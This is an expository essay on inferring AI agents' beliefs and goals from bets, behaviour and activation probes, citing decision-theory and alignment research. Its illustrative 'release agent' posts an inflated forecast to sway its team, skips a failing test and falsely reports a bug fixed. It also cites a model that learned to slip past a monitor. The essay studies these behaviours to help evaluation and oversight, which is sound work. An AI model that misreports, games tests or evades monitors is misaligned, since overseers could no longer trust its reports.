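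An evaluator who offers only the bet that pays 1 unit will record a credence of 0.6, but the agent doesn't have that credence under either course of action. The agent's betting rate is 0.3 for small bets and approaches 0.8 for very large ones.

Varying the payout gives a better measurement. Each extra unit of payout adds 0.3 to the price the agent will pay up to a payout of 0.4, and 0.8 beyond that. These two rates are the probabilities without and with the work. The payout at which the rate changes also gives the cost of the work, which is 0.4 times the 50-point improvement in probability, or 0.2. But the calculation still assumes that a unit is worth the same in both events.

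When an agent can influence an event at a cost, changing the stakes can even reverse its apparent beliefs. *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) gives the example of a manager who can secure her own employee's promotion at a cost to herself of 20 units, while a stranger's promotion is a coin toss. If a winning bet pays 100 and a losing one nothing, she bets on her employee, because she gets 80 after the cost, compared with an average of 50 from betting on the stranger. If a winning bet pays 50 and a losing one 40, she bets on the stranger, because that gives her 45 on average, while securing her employee's promotion would leave her with 30. An observer who doesn't know about her influence would think she had changed her mind about which promotion is more likely.

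### Does influence break Savage's framework?

Many decision theorists have thought so. James Joyce wrote in 1999 that the framework makes sense only when the probabilities of events don't depend on what the agent chooses. Baccelli accepts that the framework may give poor advice when they do, but shows that it can still describe the agent's behaviour.

His model covers the simplest case, in which influence costs nothing. The agent can bring about any of several sets of probabilities, and it values a bet by the set that suits the bet best:

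value of a bet = the highest expected utility among the probabilities the agent can bring about

If working had no downside for the release agent, a bet that pays 1 unit if the release ships would be worth 0.8 to it, and a bet that pays 1 unit if the release slips would be worth 0.7. These prices add up to 1.5, but they would add up to 1 for an ordinary bettor who values money equally whether the release ships or slips. The agent would also prefer either bet to a guaranteed half unit, because it can influence whether a bet pays but can't influence a guaranteed sum.

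These choices violate one of Savage's axioms, so his model can't describe them, but they fit a known variation on it. Economists had already worked out axioms for cautious agents, who consider several sets of probabilities and judge each bet by the set that is worst for it. Baccelli reverses the axiom that makes such agents welcome hedging and obtains axioms for agents with free influence. The new axioms concern only bets, so an observer can check them without seeing what the agent does to the event.

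An optimist with no influence over a release, who considers the same sets of probabilities and always assumes the best, would make exactly the same bets as an agent that can affect it. So a team can't conclude from such bets that an agent can affect a release, or even that it thinks it can. Bets can distinguish the two agents when affecting the release takes effort. If both value money in proportion to its amount, the optimist's betting rate stays at 0.8 for every payout, while the other agent's rate rises with the payout.

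### What effort reveals that bets do not

The economist Jacques Drèze suggested in 1961 that an agent's influence over events, which usually makes its beliefs harder to measure, could solve the problem of state-dependent utility. The example of the release agent shows how this could work.

Suppose again that the agent loses nothing by working, and that a unit of payout is worth 1.6 to it if the release ships and 0.4 if it slips. The evaluator doesn't know these values or the agent's credences. It offers bets that pay one amount if the release ships and another if it slips, and watches what the agent does.

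First, the evaluator fixes the payment for shipping at 1 unit and raises the payment for a slip until the agent stops working, which happens at 4 units. An agent that loses nothing by working will help the release as long as it would be better off if the release shipped, so it stops when the two outcomes are equally good for it. A unit is therefore worth four times as much to the agent if the release ships.

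Next, the evaluator looks at bets for which the agent works. Among these, the agent will give up 16 units payable on a slip for 1 more unit payable on shipping. The value of a unit accounts for a factor of 4 in that ratio. The remaining factor of 4 is the agent's odds on shipping when it works, which means a credence of 0.8.

Finally, the evaluator looks at bets for which the agent leaves the release alone. In these bets, the agent will exchange 12 units paid if the release slips for 7 paid if it ships. Dividing 12/7 by 4 gives odds of 3 to 7, or a credence of 0.3.

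If the agent had no influence, the evaluator would have only one of these exchange rates and no stopping point, so any split between credence and value would fit as long as the two credences added up to 1. Because the agent does have influence, the same values must fit two pairs of credences that each add up to 1, and only one set of values does.

The method can also measure how much the agent wants the release. Suppose shipping is worth an extra 0.8 to the agent, regardless of what the bet pays. The agent then stops working when the payment for a slip reaches 2 units more than four times the payment for shipping. The evaluator can find the 4 and the 2 separately by trying several bets. If the bet paid nothing for shipping, it would have to pay more than 2 units for a slip before the agent stopped helping.

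Baccelli gives a general condition under which an agent's choices separate its beliefs from its desires. Suppose the agent's possible actions lead to a finite number of lists of outcome probabilities, none containing a zero. The choices then determine the agent's credences if there are at least as many independent lists as possible outcomes, where lists are independent if none is a weighted combination of the others. The result also requires that the value of a unit of payoff not depend on which bet the agent holds, and that effort reduce the value of every action by the same amount. The agent doesn't have to influence the outcomes, because the same mathematics covers some cautious agents who judge every bet by their worst estimate.

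### Where the method fails

Baccelli shows that the agent's credences may not be identifiable even if it believes it can influence the probability of every outcome, contrary to what Drèze and Aldo Rustichini wrote. His counterexample has three outcomes. To illustrate it with the release, suppose the agent can attempt a risky rewrite that makes it more likely that the release ships and also more likely that the team cancels it.

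| | Ships | Slips | Cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| First account: credences without the rewrite | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| First account: credences with the rewrite | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| First account: value of a unit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second account: credences without the rewrite | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Second account: credences with the rewrite | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Second account: value of a unit | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |

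The products are the same in both accounts, so the agent makes the same bets and attempts the rewrite in the same cases. But on the first account it thinks the rewrite is as likely to lead to shipping as to cancellation, and on the second it thinks cancellation is three times as likely. The rewrite changes every probability, but the probabilities of shipping and cancellation always change together, so the evaluator never sees how the agent would respond if only one changed. Watching the agent's work as well as its bets therefore wouldn't show the evaluator which account is right.

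Baccelli's second objection is that even unique credences describe what the agent expects given each action it might take, so they don't amount to a single opinion about the event that someone else could adopt. This seems less serious for the release agent than for a person whose efforts are hidden, because the team can usually see from the logs whether the agent filed any fixes, and can match the 0.3 to the weeks in which it filed none.

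The burden of acting is a greater difficulty. *Bayesian Decision Theory and the Representation of Beliefs* (Karni 2007) models an observer who sees both the agent's action and its bet, but it lets each action affect the agent's well-being in almost any way. The point at which the agent stops working then no longer determines how much it values a unit, because a rival account can explain the same stopping point by assuming a different burden of work.

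Two different accounts of an agent's beliefs and values can predict the same choice in every case. In the first, the agent values a unit of payment equally whether or not a release ships, and thinks its work raises the chance of shipping from 30 to 80 per cent. In the second, which sounds contrived, it values a unit four times as much if the release ships, thinks its work raises the chance from about 10 to 50 per cent, and enjoys any payment roughly half as much if it works.

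The two accounts predict different choices once the agent receives news. Suppose a test gives a result that is four times as likely if the release will ship as if it won't. Before the result, both accounts imply that working adds 0.5 to the value of a 1-unit bet. Afterwards, working adds 0.31 on the first account and 0.35 on the second. An agent that needs a gain of at least 0.33 to keep working would therefore stop on the first account and continue on the second. Karni proves that, with enough variety in the actions and the news, only one set of credences fits the agent's choices, provided the agent revises them by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence.

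### Why a wrong split matters

Grant and Karni (2002) show in *Why Does it Matter that Beliefs and Valuations be Correctly Represented?* how designing incentives from the wrong account of an agent's beliefs and desires can cost money, even when that account predicts the same choices as the true one.

In one example, a producer hires an advertising agent to promote a concert, which will bring in $200, $100 or $30. A narrow campaign takes the agent 1 unit of effort and makes the three results equally likely. A wide campaign takes 3 units, makes $200 and $100 equally likely, and rules out $30. The producer can't see which campaign the agent runs, and can't make him pay her if the concert does badly. His satisfaction from a payment is the square root of the amount. Unknown to her, he also envies her, so he enjoys his pay more when she earns less.

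In the first version, envy multiplies his satisfaction by 1.5 when revenue is $100 and by 2.5 when it is $30. The producer assumes that money is worth the same to him in every case, and infers from his bets that he thinks the worst result has a probability of one half. She concludes that paying him $16 for either of the better results and nothing for the worst is just enough to get him to run the wide campaign, and she expects to keep $134.

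The agent actually gives the worst result a probability of one third. With this contract, the narrow campaign is worth 2.33 to him and the wide one is worth 2, so he runs the narrow one. The producer keeps about $99 on average, less than the $109 she could have kept by paying him $1 for a narrow campaign.

In the second version, envy adds a fixed amount to his satisfaction, 1 unit when revenue is $100 and 2 units when it is $30. Envy no longer distorts his bets, so the producer infers the right probabilities. She offers him $36 for either of the better results, but he still runs the narrow campaign because it is worth 4 to him, compared with 3.5 for the wide one. His effort depends on how much he likes each outcome, which the producer could not learn from his bets.

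The contracts fail partly because the producer pays the least she thinks will work, which leaves no room for error. In the first version, raising the payment for either of the better results from $16 to just over $23, while still paying nothing for the worst, would have secured the wide campaign and left her with about $127. But a safety margin isn't always worth paying for. In the second version, she would have had to raise the same payment to more than $56 and would have done better to settle for the narrow campaign.

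Similarly, a team that rewards its release agent for shipping may know exactly how likely the agent thinks each outcome is and still choose the wrong reward, because it doesn't know whether the agent cares about the outcome for other reasons.

### Asking about something the agent has no stake in

Tsakas proposes a way to measure beliefs without relying on the agent's influence. The evaluator asks about a proxy, a second event that is related to the event of interest but doesn't matter to the agent once the event of interest is settled.

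In one example, a paralysed man in a trial has a 50 per cent chance of receiving a new drug and otherwise gets a placebo. His wife says that if he recovers, there is an 80 per cent chance that he had the drug, and if he doesn't, a 40 per cent chance. She cares enormously whether he recovers, but whichever happens, she doesn't care which group he was in. Bets or scores that depend on the group can therefore reveal these two credences.

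If q is her credence that he will recover, the two answers have to average to the known 50 per cent:

0.8q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.5

This gives q = 0.25. The probability that he gets the placebo and recovers is then 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Half the patients get the placebo, so she thinks his chance of recovering without the drug is 0.05 / 0.5, or 10 per cent.

A team could do the same by tossing a coin to decide whether an extra tester secretly checks the release. Suppose the agent says there is a 60 per cent chance that the tester was involved if the release ships, and a 30 per cent chance if it is delayed. Its credence that the release will ship is then two thirds overall, and about 53 per cent if the tester is not involved.

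The method needs assumptions that, as Tsakas admits, can't be verified from the agent's choices. The agent has to accept the stated odds of the coin. If it learns that no tester was involved, its credence must be the same as it would have been without the experiment. And it mustn't care about the tester for some other reason, such as having to answer the tester's questions. Tsakas compares the method to the use of instrumental variables in statistics, where researchers also replace a doubtful assumption about one variable with a more plausible one about another.

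If the agent can work on the release and the team scores its answers with the Brier loss, the scoring gives it a small reason to let the release slip. Its expected loss is 0.24 if the release ships and 0.21 if it slips, because the tester's involvement is easier to guess after a slip. Giving the agent read-only access would remove this incentive.

Some of the other proposals that Tsakas reviews suit AI agents better than people, and some suit them worse. Jay Lu's 2019 method infers beliefs from the frequency of many independent choices, which is impractical for a single patient but easier with an agent that a team can run thousands of times. Jean-Yves Jaffray and Edi Karni suggested raising the stakes until they outweigh any private interest in the event. Higher stakes would make the release agent work harder, so the evaluator would measure the 80 per cent that the agent expects with its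 own help.

### What an evaluator has to vary

Suppose two agents start working on the release once a bet on shipping pays at least 0.1 units. The first values shipping at 0.3 units for its own sake, and the work costs it 0.2. The second has no interest in the release, but the work costs it only 0.05. For each agent, the work raises the chance of shipping from 30 to 80 per cent, and a unit is worth the same whether or not the release ships. An evaluator who wants to know which agent has shipping as a goal could change the conditions and record the smallest payout for which each agent works.

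| Conditions | Agent that wants the release | Agent that finds the work cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Original conditions | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The team charges 0.1 units for working | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| The work raises the chance by 25 points instead of 50 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| The agent has read-only access | It can't work | It can't work |

Making the work less effective separates the agents, whereas charging a fee raises both thresholds equally. If the work is half as effective, the agent that finds it easy needs twice the payout to justify the same effort. The other agent needs twice the total benefit, and its own interest in the release supplies a fixed part of that. Doubling the amount of work needed for the same improvement would have the same effect. Giving the agents read-only access doesn't help us measure either one's interest in the release, but it is useful for learning what an agent would bet if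 it couldn't work on the release.

The test depends on knowing how effective the agent thinks its work is. Baccelli points out that an agent's choices reflect the influence it believes it has, which may differ from its actual influence. An agent that badly wants the release but thinks its fixes are useless won't work for any payout, and neither will one that finds the work unbearable. Showing the agent an accurate record of its past fixes might tell these two apart, since only the first would then have a reason to start working.

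The value of a unit also remains uncertain unless the agent's influence is varied enough to determine it. Baccelli argues that any complete solution has to go beyond actual choices, for instance by asking people what they would choose if an event had some stated probability. An evaluator can easily ask a language model thousands of such questions. But the answers describe imagined choices, so the evaluator must then check whether the model would choose the same way when the bet is real.

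## How far does observed behaviour settle an agent's goals?

Bets are unusual behaviour, and most evaluators have to work from ordinary records of what an agent did. Machine learning researchers have developed several formal methods for inferring goals from such records and proved limits on what can be inferred.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. The system then learns a policy, or rule for acting, that collects as much reward as possible over time. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the policy and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Early methods assumed that the agent always takes the best action. Many later ones assume that it is noisily rational, meaning that it picks better actions more often but sometimes makes mistakes.

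Several reward functions always fit the observed behaviour, though some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward doesn't change an agent's choices, and neither does potential shaping, which moves reward from one step to another. Suppose the release agent gets 30 units only if the release ships. An evaluator could add 10 units for fixing the login bug and subtract them at the end of the week, or earlier if the bug returns. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that positive scaling only stretches the total rewards, while shaping only shifts them by an amount that depends on the starting point. The agent would therefore rank all its courses of action the same way under either reward function.

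A more serious ambiguity arises when the evaluator sees the agent in only one setting. Suppose the release agent works on the login bug 80 per cent of the time, and the work raises the chance of shipping from 40 to 80 per cent. In a standard model of noisy choice, the logarithm of the odds of an action equals its advantage in value over the alternative. The odds here are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, so

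value of the work itself + 0.4 × value of shipping = 1.39

Any value of shipping satisfies this equation if the value of the work changes to match.

| Account of the agent | Value of shipping | Value of the work itself | How often it works if the work adds only 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the work and doesn't care about the release | 0 | 1.39 | 80% |
| Wants the release and doesn't mind the work | 3.47 | 0 | 67% |
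| Wants the release badly and dislikes the work | 10 | −2.61 | 35% |
| Wants the release to fail but loves the work | −5 | 3.39 | 92% |

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves the general result that, whatever values one assigns to the states of the world, exactly one reward function produces the observed policy. It also shows that data from settings where actions have different effects, or from agents that discount the future differently, can determine the reward up to a constant. The last column of the table shows why. When the work is made less effective, the accounts predict different behaviour, as they do with the bets.

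*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result for a single setting to a much wider class of problems. It also includes a second gap, which is that behaviour gives no information about rewards in situations the agent never reaches. If the release agent has never been able to ship code without a review, its record doesn't show how much it would value doing so.

### Goals and mistakes

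These results assume that the evaluator knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They model an agent as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy and includes all the agent's biases and errors. They prove that any reward function fits any policy, because one can always choose a planner that ignores the reward and returns the observed policy.

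Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, might seem to rule out such a contrived planner. Suppose the release agent fixes bugs and usually gets the release out. A sensible explanation is that it wants the release and plans fairly well, with a few known weaknesses. But it might instead want nothing and follow a fixed routine, or want only to perform the actions it performs. It might even want the release to fail and plan so perversely that it keeps helping.

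Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Every account has to contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so none can be much shorter than the policy. The fixed-routine account needs only the policy and a few short instructions, so it is among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann expect the sensible account to be longer, because it has to specify a goal and a particular set of weaknesses. The perverse account is about as long as the sensible one, because it differs only in reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner reverse it back.

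Armstrong and Mindermann's argument depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible account is the shortest. They argue only that this won't happen in a reasonable language, and "reasonable" has no agreed definition. Observing more behaviour still doesn't help, because they already assume that the observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) conclude that to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, an observer needs normative assumptions, such as a view about what counts as a mistake. Dennett's rule of starting from perfect rationality is one such assumption. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational.

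Evaluators of AI agents also have evidence that the theorem leaves out. If developers rewarded an agent for getting releases out, it would be strange for that training to produce a planner that works against its own goal. The agent's internals might also show whether it compares outcomes or follows a routine. Neither kind of evidence is conclusive, but both are about the planner, which evaluators can't identify from the policy alone.

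### Scoring a candidate goal

An evaluator can ask how well a particular goal predicts what an agent does, instead of searching for the one correct goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's intentional stance into a score of this kind, called maximum entropy goal-directedness.

The evaluator chooses a utility function to represent the candidate goal. For each level of success an agent could reach, the method finds the most random behaviour that reaches it. Choosing the most random behaviour avoids assumptions about how the agent works. The method then picks the level whose behaviour best predicts the agent's choices, and measures how much better that prediction is than a random guess.

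In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, and it walks towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best model also gives that choice a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability that it gives to what the mouse does is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

A random guess gives ln 0.5, or −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. It would score 0.69 if it always went to the cheese and zero if it chose at random. A mouse that walked away from the cheese 80 per cent of the time would also score 0.19, because the score measures how unlikely the result is to be an accident, whether the mouse approaches the cheese or avoids it.

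An agent scores lower for a goal that is easy to reach. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal area without being blown over a cliff. As they widened the area from one square to four, the score for reaching it fell even though the agent still acted optimally. Many policies now did well, so success was weaker evidence of the goal. When the algorithm instead searched for the utility function that best predicted the agent's behaviour, the score stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal explained that better. Similarly, if almost anything the release agent does leads to a release on Friday, its success is weak evidence that shipping is its goal.

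The score can't always distinguish a final goal from a means to it. Suppose a new search feature can reach customers only through Friday's release, and the agent works to deliver the feature. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in such cases the agent scores at least as high with the release as its supposed goal as it does with the feature.

An agent's score for a goal depends heavily on what the evaluator measures. A policy with no randomness gets the highest possible score for the goal of performing its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would be pointless. If the evaluator omits the outcome that the agent cares about, the score may be misleadingly low. The score also describes behaviour only in the situations where the evaluator measured it, and two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if one early choice leads them into different situations.

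### Predicting behaviour in a new environment

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how far an agent's behaviour in one environment can predict its decisions in another, under assumptions that favour the evaluator. The agent has a world model and takes whichever decision is best according to that model. The evaluator can see what happens after every possible decision, including the resulting utility, which lies between 0 and 1. The agent is also grounded, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each decision match the real effects in the training environment.

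An agent is weakly predictable in a new environment if the evaluator can rule out at least one decision as a mistake under every world model that fits the data. It is strongly predictable if the evaluator can rule out every decision except one.

Their Theorem 1 covers a change that fixes some variable at a known value. The training data show the outcomes of decisions when the variable has that value, but not what the agent believes would happen in the other cases. To check whether the agent will prefer decision A to decision B, the evaluator assumes the worst outcome for A and the best outcome for B in those other cases. If A still does better overall, the evaluator can rule out B. If no pair of decisions passes this test, the agent isn't even weakly predictable.

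Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In training, 40 per cent of patients had a particular blood pressure level. At that level, treatment A worked for every patient and treatment B worked for half. The AI will now treat patients who also take a drug that puts everyone at that level. One would naturally expect it to choose A.

The preference gap is the expected utility of one treatment minus that of the other, according to the AI's world model. The smallest gaps that fit the data are

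A over B: 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4

B over A: 0 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.8

In the first line, 0.4 is the share of all training patients who had this blood pressure and did well on A, and 0.2 is the share who had it and did badly on B. The second line swaps the treatments. Nobody with this blood pressure did badly on A, and 0.2 of all training patients had it and did well on B. Both results are negative, so the evaluator can't rule out either treatment.

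The uncertainty comes from the other 60 per cent of patients, whom the AI never saw at this blood pressure. In one world model that fits all the data, A would help 80 per cent of people taking the drug and B 20 per cent. In another, A would help 40 per cent and B 80 per cent. If more than two thirds of the training patients had had this blood pressure, with the same success rates, the first line would have been positive and the evaluator could have ruled out B.

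Behaviour does provide some information here, since without it a gap could be as low as −1. Bellot and colleagues also calculate how much of that information remains under weaker assumptions. The table gives their lower bounds.

| What the evaluator knows | A over B | B over A |
|---|---|---|
| The original case | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The AI's beliefs about the training environment may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
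| In a new population, 90 per cent have this blood pressure, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| The AI pursues a proxy, which is good at least 90 per cent of the time when the measured outcome is good | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Something about blood pressure has changed, but not what | −1 | −1 |
| The AI may pursue something unrelated to the measured outcome | −1 | −1 |

The last row best matches the situation of an evaluator who wants to discover an agent's goal. Most of the paper is about the agent's beliefs when its goal is known. If the goal is also unknown, and nothing links it to what the evaluator measures, even perfect data on past behaviour cannot rule out any decision in the new environment. Observing the agent in several environments can tighten the bounds, provided the agent is grounded in each one.

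Behaviour alone also can't tell an evaluator how fair or harmful an agent believes its decisions to be. Bellot and colleagues count a decision as fair if the people affected would have had the same expected outcome as members of another group. If a decision turns out well for 70 per cent of one group, the agent might believe that all of them would have done well as members of the other group, or that none would, so the gap in expected outcomes could be anywhere from −0.7 to 0.3. The evaluator can never conclude that the agent considers its decision unfair, or that it considers the decision close to fair.

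Behaviour puts somewhat tighter limits on how much harm an agent could perceive. By the paper's definition, a decision harms people who would have done better under a default decision. Suppose the default treatment helps 70 per cent of patients and a new one helps 60 per cent. A grounded agent must then believe that switching harms between 10 and 40 per cent of patients, but it could believe any figure in that range.

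### When the evaluator misses an influence path

All these results assume that the evaluator knows a good deal about the agent's options and what they affect.

| Result | What the evaluator has to know |
|---|---|
| Reward functions in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* | Every action and the probabilities of its effects |
| The impossibility result of Armstrong and Mindermann | The complete policy and environment, and even these don't determine the goal |
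| The goal-directedness score of MacDermott and colleagues | Which choices and outcomes to measure, and how the environment responds to other policies |
| The bounds of Bellot and colleagues | The effects of every decision, and the utility that the agent maximises |

Suppose the evaluator doesn't know that the team reads the release agent's Monday forecast. The honest forecast would be 60 per cent, but the agent always posts 80 because a confident team ships more often. Inverse reinforcement learning would have to infer a reward for posting high numbers. It would then wrongly predict that the agent will keep posting them after the team stops reading.

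The goal-directedness score fails differently. MacDermott and colleagues prove that an agent always scores zero for an outcome its choices can't affect. The evaluator's causal model omits any effect of the forecast on the release, so the agent's forecasting scores zero for shipping, however strongly the forecast influences the team.

Bellot and colleagues' method needs data on every forecast that the agent could post. If the agent has only posted figures between 80 and 90 per cent, nobody has seen how the team reacts to a forecast of 20 per cent. The method also can't rule out an option that the evaluator never listed, such as messaging the team's lead directly, so the agent may still do something unsafe even if the evaluator has ruled out every unsafe decision on the list.

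### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

These methods' results depend so much on the evaluator's model that some philosophers doubt they measure a property of the agent at all. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

In some of their examples, the agent has no influence. If a corridor contains no cheese, or a stone replaces the mouse, random behaviour does as well as any other. They point out that the highest possible score is then zero, so every behaviour seems equally directed at the cheese. This objection is weak because MacDermott and colleagues present their score as a measure of evidence. A score of zero means that the behaviour provides no evidence of a goal, which seems right for a stone.

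Their point about how finely goals can be distinguished is stronger. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry, and it may or may not settle for cream cheese or for cheese it can eat only tomorrow. An evaluator can test each of these distinctions by changing the cheese, but there will always be another one to test, so behaviour probably can't determine a goal in every detail. Evaluators can still use behaviour to answer narrower questions, such as whether the release agent will try to revive a cancelled release, and the answer doesn't depend on who the evaluator is.

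Rajcic and Søgaard also describe two mice that can each see what the other does. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The release agent and its team respond to each other in a similar way. This is a serious practical limit, but a goal may exist even if nobody can compute a score for it, and Rajcic and Søgaard themselves note that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent.

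They are no more optimistic about looking inside a system, because different systems, and even different parts of one system, can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. But weights are a network's fixed settings, and most probes read activations, which change with the input. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether probes of activations can find goals.

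The part of Rajcic and Søgaard's argument that holds up is narrower than their title suggests. An evaluator has to choose the variables and the set of candidate goals, and another evaluator may reasonably choose differently. Evaluators who make the same choices should get the same score from the same behaviour. Even so, a goal that fits past behaviour can still fail to predict what the agent does next. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such scores can be useful if researchers state their assumptions.

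They would rather simulate groups of agents and watch for features such as persistence, without assuming that the agents have goals. Simulations would help with the two mice, but someone still has to decide which behaviour counts as persistence and which changes to try.

### What probes add to behaviour

An agent that fails to reach an outcome may not want it, or it may be mistaken about the world. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations by probing a model's activations as well as observing its behaviour.

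The researchers used GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI. The model received a text map of a grid and had to reach a goal square one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from fully open to maze-like. They generated ten grids for each of 30 combinations of size and wall density, and ran the model ten times on each. The model's moves became less accurate as the grids grew larger or had more walls.

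Reflecting the grids, rotating them by 90 degrees, transposing them, and swapping the start with the goal all left the difficulty the same, and none of these changes made a statistically significant difference. The model was therefore not relying on a habit such as moving to the right, which makes the goal square a better explanation of its behaviour.

Other grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. Another grid had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The model collected this key 67.3 per cent of the time and reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of runs, compared with 75.5 per cent in a matching grid without a key.

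An evaluator who saw only the locked-door grids could not tell whether the model pursued the key for its own sake. In the grids without a door, the model was still somewhat drawn to the key, even though it was useless there. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, this attraction is a learned association that competes with the assigned task, and not necessarily a second goal.

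Next, they trained probes to reconstruct the map from the model's activations. The better probe identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly. It often missed the exact positions of the model and the goal, but even in the largest grids its best estimates were on average less than two steps away. The researchers could then judge the model's moves against an approximate version of the grid as the model represented it.

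On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 57.9 per cent were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that inaccurate beliefs, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, explain a substantial share of the failures.

This result is promising, but some of the matches may be due to chance. In an open grid, two of the four moves often lead towards the goal, so a wrong move may happen to fit an inaccurate map. The decoded map explained the highest share of mistakes in fairly open grids (88.4 per cent) and the lowest in mazes (37.4 per cent), which is roughly the pattern that chance matches would produce. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded map, so the probe missed some of the model's information about the grid.

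A separate probe was used to test for plans by predicting the model's next ten moves all at once. It predicted the next move correctly 66.5 per cent of the time from activations recorded just after the model had reasoned in words, compared with 41.5 per cent from activations recorded before the reasoning. The earlier activations worked better for longer sequences. The probe predicted the first five moves correctly from them in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent for random guessing. Random guessing is easy to beat because paths through a grid often continue in the same direction, but the model still seems to represent something about its route before it starts to reason.

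The researchers couldn't show that the model uses the information their probes found. When they altered activations in a single layer at the positions the probes had read, the model's choices hardly changed. They had to alter every layer at once, and at other positions in the text, to have an effect. This is weaker evidence than the Othello experiment provided, where altering the encoded board changed the network's moves.

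The probes could find roughly where the model placed the goal square, but the evidence that it was trying to get there came from the prompt, which had told it to. The experiment shows how to judge behaviour against an agent's beliefs when the evaluator already has a good idea of what the agent is trying to do.

### When beliefs and goals are both unknown

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses tools that would detect when a model is trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. To test such a tool, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and each label is a claim about the model's beliefs and goals.

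Smith and colleagues describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing any two helps to predict the third. Biologists can make reasonable guesses about an animal's drives, such as feeding and fleeing, and use its actions to infer what it believes. With a language model, researchers know the actions but are unsure about its beliefs and its desires. The actions fit many combinations of the two, just as an agent's bets can fit several combinations of credences and values.

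Even a successful trick may not be intended to deceive anyone. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it whines the same way when its owner is clearly sceptical, habit is a better explanation than an intention to deceive. Smith and colleagues raise the same question about a model that another research team had trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have planned to get around the monitor or simply acquired a reflex.

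It is hard to hold an AI's beliefs fixed while testing its goals, because a prompt can change them. Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very difficult to make Gemini stop claiming this. Gemini may have believed what it was told, in which case it wasn't lying. But when they gave it a dramatic scenario from a published honesty test, it replied with stage directions, as if writing fiction. In scenarios from that test, it nearly always returned to its own identity when told to stop roleplaying. The same kind of false statement could therefore be an honest mistake, fiction or a lie.

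Smith and colleagues suggest that agents may be easier to study than chatbots, because an agent's actions can contradict what it says, but they warn that realistic tasks allow more rival explanations of its behaviour. Suppose the release agent tells its team that the login bug is fixed when it isn't. It may want the release badly enough to mislead them, or it may believe its fix worked. If its logs show that it had just read a failing test for that bug and then marked the test to be skipped, an honest mistake becomes much less likely. The evaluator would still have to find out whether the agent skips failing tests out of habit, for instance by checking if it also skips them when the team has no deadline.

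## Which predicted outcomes belong to an agent's plan?

When the release agent marks a failing test to be skipped, it may foresee that the release will ship on Friday, that its Monday forecast will come true and that some customers won't be able to log in. It probably didn't skip the test to lock customers out. Philosophers say that an agent intends the effects it is trying to produce and merely foresees the other effects it expects.

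An agent can be as confident of a side effect as of the outcome it intends, so its confidence doesn't show which outcomes belong to its plan. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give the example of Bob, who sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance and knows that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He may be equally sure of both outcomes, but he intends only the insurance payment.

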